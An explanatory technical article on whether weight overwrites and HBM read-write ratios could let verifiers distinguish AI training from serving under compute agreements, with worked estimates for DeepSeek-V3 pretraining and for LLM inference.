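# Weight Writes and Memory Read-Write Ratios as Signs of AI Training

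## What training writes to memory, and the proposal to watch for it

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training runs the network on data and repeatedly corrects the weights to find good values for them. Serving, mostly called inference in the technical literature, means using the finished model to answer requests. Every correction during training overwrites the weights, whereas serving mostly just reads them. Since 2024 a few researchers have suggested that a verifier (a party that checks how the operator of a data center uses its chips) could use this difference to tell training from serving.

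Both run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Close to its arithmetic circuits a GPU has small, fast caches, but these hold tens of megabytes and a large model takes up many gigabytes. The weights therefore sit in the chip's main memory, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of it. A circuit called the memory controller carries out every read and write between the chip and this memory. The biggest models exceed the HBM of any single chip, so operators cut the weights into shards and place one on each of many chips, as Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

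### One training step

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, also called the optimizer step.

In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the network layer by layer. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the chip reads the weights from HBM, computes the layer's outputs (the activations) and writes many of them to HBM for the backward pass to use.

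The backward pass works through the layers in reverse. It starts from the network's error and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how strongly and in which direction a small change to that weight would change the error. To do this, the chip reads the weights again, along with the stored activations, and writes the gradients to HBM without yet changing the weights. When a batch is too large to process at once, the training program splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights, which is called gradient accumulation.

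They change in the optimizer step. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square. Leaving out a small correction that matters mainly in the first steps, its update of a weight $w$ is

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

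Here $m$ and $v$ are the running averages, which together make up the optimizer state, $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, and the remaining symbols are constants. For each weight, the chip reads four numbers ($g$, $m$, $v$ and $w$) and writes back three. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes read and 12 written. Many training programs also keep a two-byte copy of each weight for the forward and backward passes, and refreshing that copy brings the writes to 14 bytes. This update does very little arithmetic per byte, which fits Gargiulo and Kulp's expectation that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move in and out of memory, limits this phase.

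### One served request

Serving a model needs only the forward pass, with no gradients or optimizer step. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two phases of serving. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens together, reading the weights and writing a KV cache to HBM. This cache stores attention data so that the model can refer back to earlier tokens without recomputing them. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it rereads the weights, reads the existing KV cache, and appends one entry to it.

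Computing power tends to limit prefill, while memory bandwidth tends to limit decode because the chip has to read the model's weights from HBM to produce a single token. Operators reduce this bottleneck by decoding for many users at once, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user in the batch.

The weights do not change while a model is being served. *RADAR* (2021), a scheme for detecting attacks that corrupt a model in memory, relies on this when it compares the weights with a stored signature as they move from main memory into the on-chip caches. An operator serving a model occasionally writes to the weight region to load the model or swap in a newer version, so a single write there is weak evidence of training. Training differs in that it rewrites the same weights repeatedly.

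### Why an agreement would need to tell them apart

The distinction matters for any agreement that would limit training but leave existing AI products running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China restrict the scale of training while preserving access to current applications. The AI Futures Project's plan, AI 2040: Plan A, would go further and pause all new training runs worldwide for a time. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the pause would probably rely on inference-only verification, which Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines as mechanisms to establish that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models.

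Counting GPUs shows what an operator could do with them but not what the operator is doing, because the same GPU can run both training and inference. Without a test of the workload, the only safe course is to switch the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

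### The proposal

The idea of watching the weights comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which covers a milder setting, namely what a cloud company could learn about the work its customers run. At the time, a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report very large training runs, and cloud companies seemed well placed to notice them. An appendix lists ten attributes of a workload that a provider might observe. One is "Modification of weights in memory", and most of the others are familiar quantities such as power draw, network traffic and hours of use.

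Training has to change the weights in memory. The weights and activations are typically the only large data structures there, so a monitor should be able to observe whether the chip writes to the region that holds the weights. Heim and colleagues add that the size and frequency of these updates relate to the amount of compute used, so the monitor might also show how much training is happening.

Heim and colleagues then rate the attribute for practicality. They rate its ease of implementation "Not currently possible", a verdict they give to none of the other nine attributes, each of which a provider could collect with existing tools or with the customer's consent. The attribute does better than most on resistance to circumvention. They think a customer could disguise power draw or network traffic with a substantial loss of efficiency, but they call it difficult to hide changes to the weights,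 because training must modify weights in memory "to be highly performant." That wording implies that slower ways exist. An operator might, for instance, keep the working copy of the weights in the server's ordinary memory and accept the delay of moving data back and forth.

The argument needs some repair before anyone could build on it, because HBM holds other large data besides weights and activations. During training, the gradients and optimizer state can together take up more room than the weights. During serving, the KV cache can grow to many gigabytes, and every token adds new entries. A monitor that only detected heavy writing to a large block of memory would therefore flag ordinary chatbots. It would have to identify the block that holds the weights, and Shavit, who proposed taking occasional snapshots of the weights, had already pointed out that this is awkward because different training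 programs put them in different places.

The link to compute is looser than it looks, too. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. One step on a batch of $B$ tokens with a model of $N$ weights therefore costs roughly $6NB$ operations, and a run of $S$ steps costs

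$$C \approx 6\,N\,B\,S$$

A verifier who watches the weight region could learn $N$ from its size and $S$ by counting overwrites, but could not infer the batch size $B$ from either number. With 10 billion weights, one overwrite corresponds to about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations if the batch holds a million tokens, and ten times as many if it holds ten million.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of training that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so a monitor watching only the original weights would detect no writes. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that restricting which parameters can change also restricts what the training can do. LoRA seems well suited to adapting an existing model, but not to training a frontier model from scratch. How much this gap in monitoring matters depends on what the agreement forbids.

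Eight months after Heim and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart took up the idea in a much harsher setting, where the adversary is a state with a large budget and full control of its own data centers. They list monitoring weight changes under speculative differences between training and inference, rate its feasibility as medium, and estimate that it would take under three years to develop. They also say it is unclear how to implement it and how reliable it would be. The only earlier work they cite for it is Heim and colleagues' paper.

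The change of adversary also weakens the assurance that circumvention would be "difficult, because it would be slow." Scher and Thiergart estimate that an operator could fake a different signal, the share of a chip's computing power in use, by training less efficiently, at an added cost of perhaps 20 percent. They consider that within a state's means. By that standard, a slowdown is a defense only if it is severe, and neither report estimates its size.

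### What researchers have tested instead

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a monitor that watches writes to the weights, and the closest experiments measure something else.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and memory utilization. Memory utilization is the share of time the memory is busy with either reads or writes, so none of the nine is a count of writes. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) did not rely on built-in readings, arguing that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. They instead gave the GPU puzzles to solve and inferred from the delays how busy it was. For the same reason, a write counter would need output that the operator cannot edit.

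Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and could recognize training largely by its optimizer step. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. This working definition of training relies on the same event that Heim and colleagues wanted to detect in memory, but researchers detect it from the electricity the GPU draws.

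Designers of whole verification systems have mostly avoided relying on the chip's memory. The system in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* relies on taps on the network cables between machines and on spot checks that recompute a sample of the declared work. Memory checks are optional. Cankaya avoids depending on monitors inside the chip because new AI hardware takes years to arrive and nobody has solved the problem of proving that an advanced chip is free of hidden tampering. Both reasons count against a weight monitor that needs its own circuit on the chip, but less against one that could run on existing chips, if that is possible.

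### Two markers

"Training writes and serving reads" can mean two different measurements.

One measure is the write interval, the time between two successive overwrites of the same weight. It concerns a single region of memory and is the subject of the entry by Heim and colleagues. To measure it, a verifier has to know where the weights are and see either the addresses of the writes or the changed contents. The interval is the length of one step in ordinary training and the time between weight loads for a model in service.

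The other is the read-write ratio, the total bytes the chip reads from HBM over a stated period divided by the total bytes it writes. Calculating it requires only those two totals, without knowing where anything is stored. Heim and colleagues mention that chip makers' existing performance tools already measure how much data moves to and from an accelerator's memory, so the ratio is much closer to what can be collected today. The drawback is that activations, gradients and cache entries all count as writes too, and overwriting the weights may account for only a small part of the total.

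A rough calculation shows that memory traffic can have a low read-write ratio even when no weights are being written. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights at two bytes each, or 20 gigabytes, and every token adds 200 kilobytes to the KV cache (real models vary severalfold). Decoding one token for one user reads 20 gigabytes of weights and writes 200 kilobytes, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Decoding for a hundred users together lowers the ratio to about 1,000 to 1, not counting reads of the cache. Prefill of a 10,000-token prompt in a single pass reads the same 20 gigabytes but writes 2 gigabytes of cache, so the ratio is 10 to 1, and it falls further once activations spill out of the on-chip caches into HBM. The Adam update reads 16 bytes for every 14 it writes, or about 1.1 to 1. A server that takes in long documents and returns one-word answers could therefore have a ratio much closer to an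 optimizer step's than to a chatbot's, although its weights may not have changed for months.

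## A pretraining run counted in writes: DeepSeek-V3

That calculation used a made-up model, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published enough about one of its own models to repeat the count for a real training run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the chips, batch sizes, number formats and cost. This section counts writes during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours in V3's official training.

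### One overwrite every 20 seconds

Pretraining ran on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs and used 14.8 trillion tokens, in sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek started with batches of 3,072 sequences, raised them gradually to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens, and then left them alone. A full batch therefore holds

$$15{,}360 \times 4{,}096 \approx 62.9 \text{ million tokens}$$

and the remaining 14.3 trillion tokens took about 228,000 steps. If the batch grew steadily before that, the early part adds some 15,000 steps, for a total near 243,000. The running time follows from the chip-hours:

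$$\frac{2{,}664{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}}{2{,}048 \text{ chips}} \approx 1{,}301 \text{ hours} \approx 54 \text{ days}$$

The run's 243,000 steps over 54 days average one every 19.3 seconds. The early steps must have been shorter, perhaps 4 seconds at the smallest batch size, so steps at the full batch size would have taken about 19.9 seconds.

All of that is derived, but DeepSeek's engineers later published a measured time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 19.926 seconds per step and 272.8 billion tokens a day. Together, these figures imply a batch of 62.9 million tokens, so the batch size checks out as well.

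The optimizer updates all 671 billion of V3's weights at every step, even though a single token uses only 37 billion of them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 "routed experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and the model sends each token to only eight of these experts. But a batch has so many tokens that the average expert processes about 2 million of them. By the end of pretraining, the chips had overwritten each weight roughly 243,000 times.

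The write interval can change within one project even when the batch size does not. After pretraining, DeepSeek adapted the model to longer texts in two phases of 1,000 steps each, first with 1,920 sequences of 32K tokens per step and then with 480 sequences of 128K. Both phases used about 63 million tokens per step, as in pretraining. The 2,000 steps took 119,000 chip-hours, so if all 2,048 chips took part, a step lasted about 105 seconds on average, five times as long as in pretraining. Attention takes more computation over long sequences.

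Across other recent runs, the number of overwrites varies far more than the amount of data, mainly because developers choose very different batch sizes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 3.5 million updates for a dense model (one without experts) and 2 million for a mixture-of-experts model, both trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. At the large-batch extreme, the 400-billion-weight Trinity Large (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026) and the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) were trained with batches of 100 million tokens or more. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) is near the small-batch end.

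| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Optimizer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, dense | 10.5 trillion | 2.1 million, later 8.4 million | 3.5 million |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 20 trillion | 6.3 million | 3.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 447,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 12.6 million, rising to 62.9 million | 243,000 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 100.7 million, later 134.2 million | 139,000 |

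Except for LLM-jp-4, the step counts are calculations: tokens divided by batch size.

Trinity Large, which trained on 2,048 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, had an interval of roughly 2 seconds to three minutes between steps. Sirovatka and colleagues set an alarm to go off if no step finished within three minutes, so a normal step must have taken less than that. A full batch would take about 2 seconds if every chip ran at its peak arithmetic rate, which no real run achieves. V3's 20 seconds is well within this range.

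### Ten bytes per weight

V3's optimizer is AdamW, a close variant of Adam. The Adam update described earlier wrote 14 bytes per weight, but DeepSeek saved some of that by keeping both running averages in BF16, a two-byte number format. It kept the master copy of each weight, the one the optimizer updates, at four bytes. With a two-byte working copy for the forward and backward passes, the chip writes

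$$4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 \text{ bytes per weight}$$

at each step, and reads 12 (four for the gradient, four for the master weight, two for each average). The size of the working copy is an assumption. DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, a one-byte format, and a one-byte working copy would bring the writes down to nine.

If the cluster divides this work evenly, each chip handles 328 million weights and writes about 3.3 gigabytes per step. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to NVIDIA's H100 but with slower links between chips and less capacity for high-precision arithmetic. If it has the H100's memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second, writing 3.3 gigabytes takes about one millisecond, and the reads bring the total to a little over two.

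So the weight update that defines training occupies the memory for about two milliseconds in every 20 seconds. But Zhao and colleagues measured 0.29 seconds for the optimizer phase, more than a hundred times longer. This is probably because the model is not divided neatly among the chips, and they have to exchange gradients and new weights over the network.

### Sharding and the copies it leaves

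DeepSeek split V3's layers into 16 pipeline stages, which process data in sequence, and gave each stage 128 chips. Groups of 64 chips divide a stage's experts among themselves, so each stage has two copies of its experts. Each of the 128 chips also holds all of the stage's other weights, such as those for attention. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, which requires two copies of the model's weights.

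Chips with the same weights process different data but must all finish the step with the same new values. In the simplest arrangement, they add up their gradients over the network, and then every chip performs the full update. This repeats work and requires every chip to store the complete optimizer state for the weights it holds. DeepSeek instead used ZeRO-1, which also shards the optimizer state. Each chip updates only its own slice and sends the results to the other chips that need them.

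This makes the optimizer state cheap, but it doesn't get rid of the working copies. From the published dimensions, about 654 billion of V3's weights belong to routed experts, leaving 17 billion for everything else. For one pipeline stage, a chip holds roughly

$$\frac{654}{16 \times 64} + \frac{17}{16} \approx 1.7 \text{ billion weights}$$

and DualPipe doubles this to 3.4 billion. At each step, the chip writes eight bytes for each of the 328 million weights in its optimizer slice, or 2.6 gigabytes. It then writes two bytes for every one of its 3.4 billion working weights, or 6.8 gigabytes. The total is 9.4 gigabytes, nearly three times the even split. Without sharding of the optimizer state, it would be 34.

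The copies also partly explain the 0.29 seconds. Each chip has a network port that carries up to 50 gigabytes per second. If all 6.8 gigabytes of new weights came through that port, the transfer would take 0.14 seconds. The gradients also have to cross the network.

The imbalance can get much larger. For Nemotron-H, NVIDIA cut each layer's matrices into eight pieces and spread the optimizer state over 768 copies of the model. In the version with 56 billion weights, each chip would then hold working copies of 7 billion weights but the optimizer state for only 9 million. In one update, it would write about 0.1 gigabytes of master weights and running averages, and 14 gigabytes of new working weights, nearly all of them computed by other chips.

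Some developers also repeat the update on purpose. DeepSeek trained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mostly with Muon, an optimizer that needs the complete gradient matrix for a block of weights, so DeepSeek could not split the optimizer state at arbitrary points. For the weights outside the experts, it limits how many chips share the optimizer work and has any additional groups of chips compute the same update. This takes extra arithmetic but saves memory overall. A verifier adding up writes across the cluster would count those updates several times.

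Trinity Large is a harder case because Sirovatka and colleagues trained it with fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the working weights as well as the optimizer state across groups of 128 chips. Shortly before a chip uses a layer, it collects the weights it is missing from the other chips in its group, and it frees the space afterward. The chips therefore keep writing weights into HBM during the forward and backward passes, even though the values have not changed since the last optimizer step. A monitor that counted every weight write would record far too short an interval between updates, so it would also have to check whether the values had changed.

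V3's updates also left a trace outside HBM. DeepSeek kept a running average of the model's weights in the servers' ordinary memory and refreshed it after each training step, to estimate early how well the finished model would perform. Training didn't require the average, so an operator who wanted to hide a run could leave it out.

### Everything else a step writes

Each chip writes a great deal of other data between weight updates. The amounts below are estimates from V3's published dimensions, and the activation figure in particular could easily be off by a factor of two.

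Adding up gradients makes each chip write about 820 gigabytes per step, nearly 90 times as much as the weight update with all its copies. This estimate assumes that every micro-batch is one sequence. With 16 stages, the 2,048 chips form 128 parallel pipelines, and each pipeline processes 120 of the batch's 15,360 sequences. Each chip therefore adds to its stored gradients 120 times per step, each time for the 1.7 billion weights of one stage. DeepSeek stored these running totals as four-byte numbers, so each addition reads 6.8 gigabytes and writes 6.8 gigabytes back. Clearing the totals for the next step takes another 13.6 gigabytes of writes, also more than the update, if the program does it by writing zeros.

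Activations add still more. For one token in one layer, the attention calculation produces about 160 kilobytes of queries, keys, values and outputs. The eight routed experts and one shared expert that process the token produce about another 290 kilobytes. The backward pass writes a gradient for most of these numbers and recomputes some activations that DeepSeek chose not to store. Together, the two passes write roughly one megabyte per token per layer. Each chip handles the equivalent of 30,720 tokens going through all 61 layers, which gives about 1,870 gigabytes.

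To count reads, we assume the chip reads everything in this last group twice. It reads an activation once for the next operation in the forward pass and again for the backward pass. It reads an activation's gradient once to carry the error back to the previous layer and once to compute the gradients of the weights. For every micro-batch, the chip also reads the working weights once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

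| Estimated HBM traffic per chip in one V3 step | Read (GB) | Written (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and their gradients | 3,750 | 1,870 |
| Adding up the weight gradients | 820 | 820 |
| Using the weights in both passes | 820 | 0 |
| Optimizer update, including working copies | 4 | 9 |
| Total | about 5,400 | about 2,700 |

The read-write ratio of the whole step comes out at 2 to 1, and the weight update makes up about 0.35 percent of the writes. If the activation traffic were half or twice this estimate, the share would still be between 0.2 and 0.6 percent.

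If the chips skipped only the optimizer step, computing gradients for 20 seconds and then discarding them, the ratio would rise from 1.99 to 2.00. A verifier with only the two totals could not tell this machine, whose weights never change, from one that is training a frontier model.

The ratio of 2 is a rough estimate. It depends mostly on how often the chip reads each activation back. With one read per write, the step's ratio would be about 1.3, and with three it would be about 2.7. The H800 reads activations from HBM in a two-byte format, writes one-byte versions back, and then reads those again to multiply them. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build the conversion into the transfer, which would remove some of these reads and writes. The same training run could then have a different ratio on a newer chip.

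All of these values are far below the 1,000 to 1 estimated earlier for decoding with a hundred users. The ratio may therefore still help to distinguish training from that kind of serving, but it is writes of activations and gradients that lower it, not writes of weights. Reading the totals every few milliseconds would give a verifier a better chance of catching the weight update, when the chip writes nearly as much as it reads, or more. But adding up gradients also involves about as much writing as reading, so a short dip in the ratio could come from either.

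### Measurements on smaller systems

The update was once much easier to notice. *Demystifying BERT* (Pati, Aga and colleagues, 2021) profiled the training of BERT Large, a language model with about 340 million weights, on a single AMD GPU. The optimizer was LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for large batches. It read four times as much data as the model's size and took 7 to 20 percent of each step, more than anything except the model's main layers.

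Pati and colleagues found that LAMB's share was larger with small batches, because the time an update takes depends on the number of weights, while the forward and backward passes take longer with more tokens. Number formats with fewer bits also raised the share, because they roughly halved the time for the two passes but did not speed up the update. Gradient accumulation lowers the share because it performs only one update for many micro-batches. In a modeled system that split BERT over eight GPUs and used a larger batch, LAMB's share became negligible.

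Each of V3's chips happens to hold the optimizer state for almost as many weights as BERT Large has in total, but it does much more work between updates. In their main configuration, Pati and colleagues gave the GPU 4,096 tokens per step. A V3 chip handles the equivalent of 30,720, and each token uses about a hundred times as many weights, so the chip does roughly 800 times as much arithmetic before the next update. This is why the optimizer takes only 1.5 percent of the time in V3, down from 7 to 20 percent in BERT. Most of that 1.5 percent is probably spent on the network.

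These are shares of time rather than of bytes written. For memory traffic, *TokenJoule* (2026) offers a useful check on paper estimates like the one above. It models the traffic in language-model training and serving, and compares the predictions with hardware counters over 99 runs on NVIDIA A100 chips. The predictions for HBM traffic were off by 5.3 percent on average. The error was 263 percent when the model left out the on-chip cache, and 43.5 percent when it assumed an unlimited cache.

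The cache matters this much because the chip puts each result in the cache first and writes it to HBM only when it needs the space for something else. If the program overwrites the result before then, the HBM write never happens. In V3, the main list of activations for one 4,096-token sequence takes 59 megabytes, more than an H100's 50-megabyte cache, so a large part of it probably spills into HBM. Less would spill with shorter sequences.

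Software has a similar influence. Pati and colleagues found that combining the small operations of layer normalization, a common step, into a single program cut the step's memory traffic by a factor of six to eight. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) identifies the speed of HBM reads and writes as a core bottleneck for layer normalization and activations on AMD's MI300X. An engineer optimizing a training program could therefore change its read-write ratio considerably without changing how often it updates the weights.

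V3 is also an extreme case, and its 0.35 percent doesn't hold for all training. Nemotron-H-56B processed only about 1,000 tokens per chip between updates, compared with V3's 30,720, and each chip had twice as many working weights to refresh. Its batch had one sequence for each of the 768 copies of the model, so it didn't need to accumulate gradients over micro-batches. If the gradients took four bytes each and the chip wrote them once, it would write 28 gigabytes of gradients along with the 14 gigabytes of new weights. The weights would then be at most a third of the writes, and activations would lower their share further, perhaps to a tenth.

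## A serving system counted in reads and writes

V3's estimated ratio of 2 to 1 helps identify training only if serving has a different ratio. The usual figure for serving comes from *Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2025), in which Microsoft Research engineers were looking for a cheaper replacement for HBM and not thinking about verification. The paper argues that serving hardly uses HBM's ability to write.

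### Memory designed for reading

Legtchenko and colleagues estimate that, for each token, a chip reads tens of gigabytes of weights and KV cache and writes at most a few megabytes to the cache, so reads outnumber writes by over 1,000 to 1. They propose a type of memory that keeps data for hours or days and writes more slowly than HBM, in return for faster reads, lower energy use and more capacity.

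In some of the candidate technologies, each memory cell survives only a limited number of writes, so Legtchenko and colleagues had to estimate how often serving overwrites its data. They describe weight updates as bulk overwrites that happen when an operator replaces the model, typically hours or more apart. They considered updates every hour, which come to about 44,000 overwrites per cell over a five-year lifetime, and updates every second, which come to about 158 million.

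V3's training overwrites weights more often than hourly model replacement but less often than once-per-second replacement. At one optimizer step every 20 seconds, five years of continuous training would overwrite each weight about 8 million times. That is 180 times as often as replacing the model hourly and one-twentieth as often as replacing it every second. The once-per-second case is a demanding design target for a future with more varied models, and Legtchenko and colleagues don't claim that anyone replaces whole models that often.

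The KV cache gets more writes than the weights. *FlashAccel* (2026), a design for GPUs with fast flash memory, estimates 988 megabytes of cache writes per second on each GPU. Slides by Legtchenko and colleagues for a workshop version of *Storage Class Memory is Dead, All Hail Managed-Retention Memory* (2025) give the weights and the cache about half of HBM each. Half of an H200's memory is about 70 gigabytes, so at FlashAccel's rate the chip would write enough data to fill the cache region in about 71 seconds. V3's training steps took about 105 seconds when DeepSeek was adapting it to long texts. A verifier who mistook the cache for the weights would therefore measure a write interval close to that of training.

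### Decode on paper

The claim of 1,000 to 1 is easy to check for a particular model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. The widely used Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), each token adds 4,096 bytes to the cache in every layer, or about 0.33 megabytes across all layers. An older attention design without shared heads would need eight times as much, which is where the figure of "a few megabytes" per entry comes from.

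Let $M$ be the size of the weights, $K$ the cache entry for one token, $B$ the number of users and $L$ the number of earlier tokens in each user's context. If cache entries are the only writes, one decode step has a read-write ratio of

$$R = \frac{M + BKL}{BK} = \frac{M}{BK} + L \approx \frac{427{,}000}{B} + L$$

With one user and 4,096 tokens of context, the chips read 141 gigabytes and write 0.33 megabytes, a ratio of about 430,000 to 1. With 256 users, they read the weights once for all of them but also read 256 separate caches. That makes 484 gigabytes of reads and 84 megabytes of writes, or about 5,800 to 1.

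Adding users can't push this ratio below $L$, because each new token requires reading $L$ earlier entries and writing one. Legtchenko and colleagues recognize that batching reduces the reads, but they correctly maintain that reads still dominate serving. If users' contexts are longer than 1,000 tokens, the ratio stays above 1,000 to 1 for any number of users.

But the formula leaves out the activations. In Llama 3 70B, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 8,192 numbers, and the widest part of each layer works with several times as many. The main operations in each layer output a total of about 154,000 numbers per token, or 0.31 megabytes, which is 75 times what the layer writes to the KV cache.

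If all of these activations reached HBM, a decode step for 256 users would write 6.4 gigabytes instead of 84 megabytes, and the ratio would fall to about 77 to 1. The model and its caches need at least four H200s. If an operator splits every layer across eight chips, the chips divide the widest activations among themselves, but each one writes its own full copy of the narrower vectors. This would roughly triple total writes and lower the ratio to about 25 to 1.

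Whether the activations reach HBM depends on the on-chip cache. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for simpler HBM, describes activations of tens of megabytes in prefill and much smaller ones in decode. For 256 users, the largest single activation in this model is about 29 megabytes, which would fit in an H100's 50-megabyte cache. However, about 1.7 gigabytes of weights also pass through that cache in every layer. In the simulation behind *TokenJoule*, large weight matrices push older data out of the cache, and the same effect here could send many of the activations to HBM. The calculated read-write ratio could therefore be anywhere between 25 to 1 and 5,800 to 1.

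### Prefill on paper

There is much less doubt that activations spill from cache into memory during prefill, because the chips process thousands of tokens in one pass. With 8,192 tokens, the largest activation takes up about 940 megabytes, far more than the cache can hold even when the activation is split across eight chips. The pass reads 140 gigabytes of weights and writes about 204 gigabytes, nearly all of it activations. If the chips read each activation back once, the ratio of reads to writes is 1.7 to 1. Counting only KV cache writes would have given about 50 to 1.

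For a pass over $T$ tokens, the same assumptions give

$$R \approx 1 + \frac{5{,}600}{T}$$

Serving programs often cut a long prompt into chunks and make one pass for each, so $T$ is the chunk size. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the ratio of reads to writes is 3.7 to 1. Large matrix multiplications may read the same inputs several times, which would raise the ratio, but the ratio for prefill is still close to the estimate for V3's training.

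### What the counters recorded

Measurements strongly support the estimates of reads. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, took 177 profiles of HBM traffic during decode on two generations of NVIDIA chips. On the older generation, they compared three models with 7 to 14 billion weights over the same range of batch sizes and context lengths. Measured reads differed from the combined size of the weights and KV caches by less than 0.2 percent on average. They did not check writes in this way, and they note that writes include more than the new cache entries.

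That additional traffic is large. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, ran four small models on an H100 with as many simultaneous requests as its memory could hold. Each request had a prompt of 161 tokens and an answer of 338. They recorded reads and writes as percentages of the memory's maximum throughput, so dividing reads by writes gives the read-write ratio.

| Model | Requests at once | Decode, counting only KV writes | Decode, measured | Prefill, measured |
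|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 512 | 360 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| OPT-2.7B | 256 | 390 to 1 | 10.4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 128 | 530 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 | 730 to 1 | 42 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |

The third column shows the ratios predicted by the decode formula for these models with an average context of 330 tokens. The predicted ratios are too high by a factor of 17 to 41. Counting every activation brings them closer to the measured values, but the prediction for Llama-2-7B is still 54 to 1, twice the measured ratio. The remaining writes may come from temporary results in the attention code and from the step that picks the next token.

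The 1,000-to-1 ratio includes only the writes that decode requires, and real software writes far more. It is uncertain how well this finding applies to large models. The two Llama models had higher ratios than the two smaller models, but they also ran with fewer requests. Longer contexts should raise the ratio because they add cache reads, whereas splitting a model across chips should lower it. For a 70-billion-weight model with many users, a ratio in the tens or low hundreds to one seems more likely than 5,800 to 1.

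The prefill estimate is more accurate. Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026) measured a running server with a separate program that read the GPU's hardware counters every 10 milliseconds, in *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*. The GB10 is a desktop chip whose GPU shares ordinary memory with the main processor. The server was running Mistral 7B for one user, with a prompt of 1,510 tokens. Prefill read 38.2 GiB and wrote 7.9 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), a ratio of 4.8 to 1.

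If we count Mistral's activations the same way as for the 70-billion-weight model, we get a prediction of 5.1 megabytes of writes per prompt token. The measured figure was 5.6. The GPU read more than the simple formula assumes, and Panigrahy and colleagues think this is because the server processed the prompt in chunks. Their counters sit at the on-chip cache, so the counts may include data that the GPU overwrote before it reached memory. The true ratio of reads to writes could therefore be higher than 4.8 to 1.

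After prefill, the same GPU read 13.47 GiB for each token it produced and wrote very little. The published totals are too rounded to give an exact read-to-write ratio for decode, but they imply that it was above roughly 70 to 1. Prefill lasted 0.4 seconds and decode about 13 seconds. A verifier who averaged over the whole request could get a ratio in the hundreds, while one who looked at every 10-millisecond sample would first see about 40 samples that resemble training.

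### Weight writes without training

Tracking the weights directly avoids confusing them with activations, but serving also writes weights, and those writes can still be mistaken for training. While a model loads, the chip writes a great deal and reads almost nothing, so the read-write ratio can drop below 1, lower than in any part of training estimated so far.

*JointServe* (2026), which describes a system for running several models on limited memory, reports that loading a 15.2-gigabyte model from the server's ordinary memory onto the GPU takes 0.63 seconds. A full restart, which also reads the model from disk and sets up the serving software, takes 67.76 seconds. Operators who want to switch models often therefore have a strong reason to keep the weights in ordinary memory.

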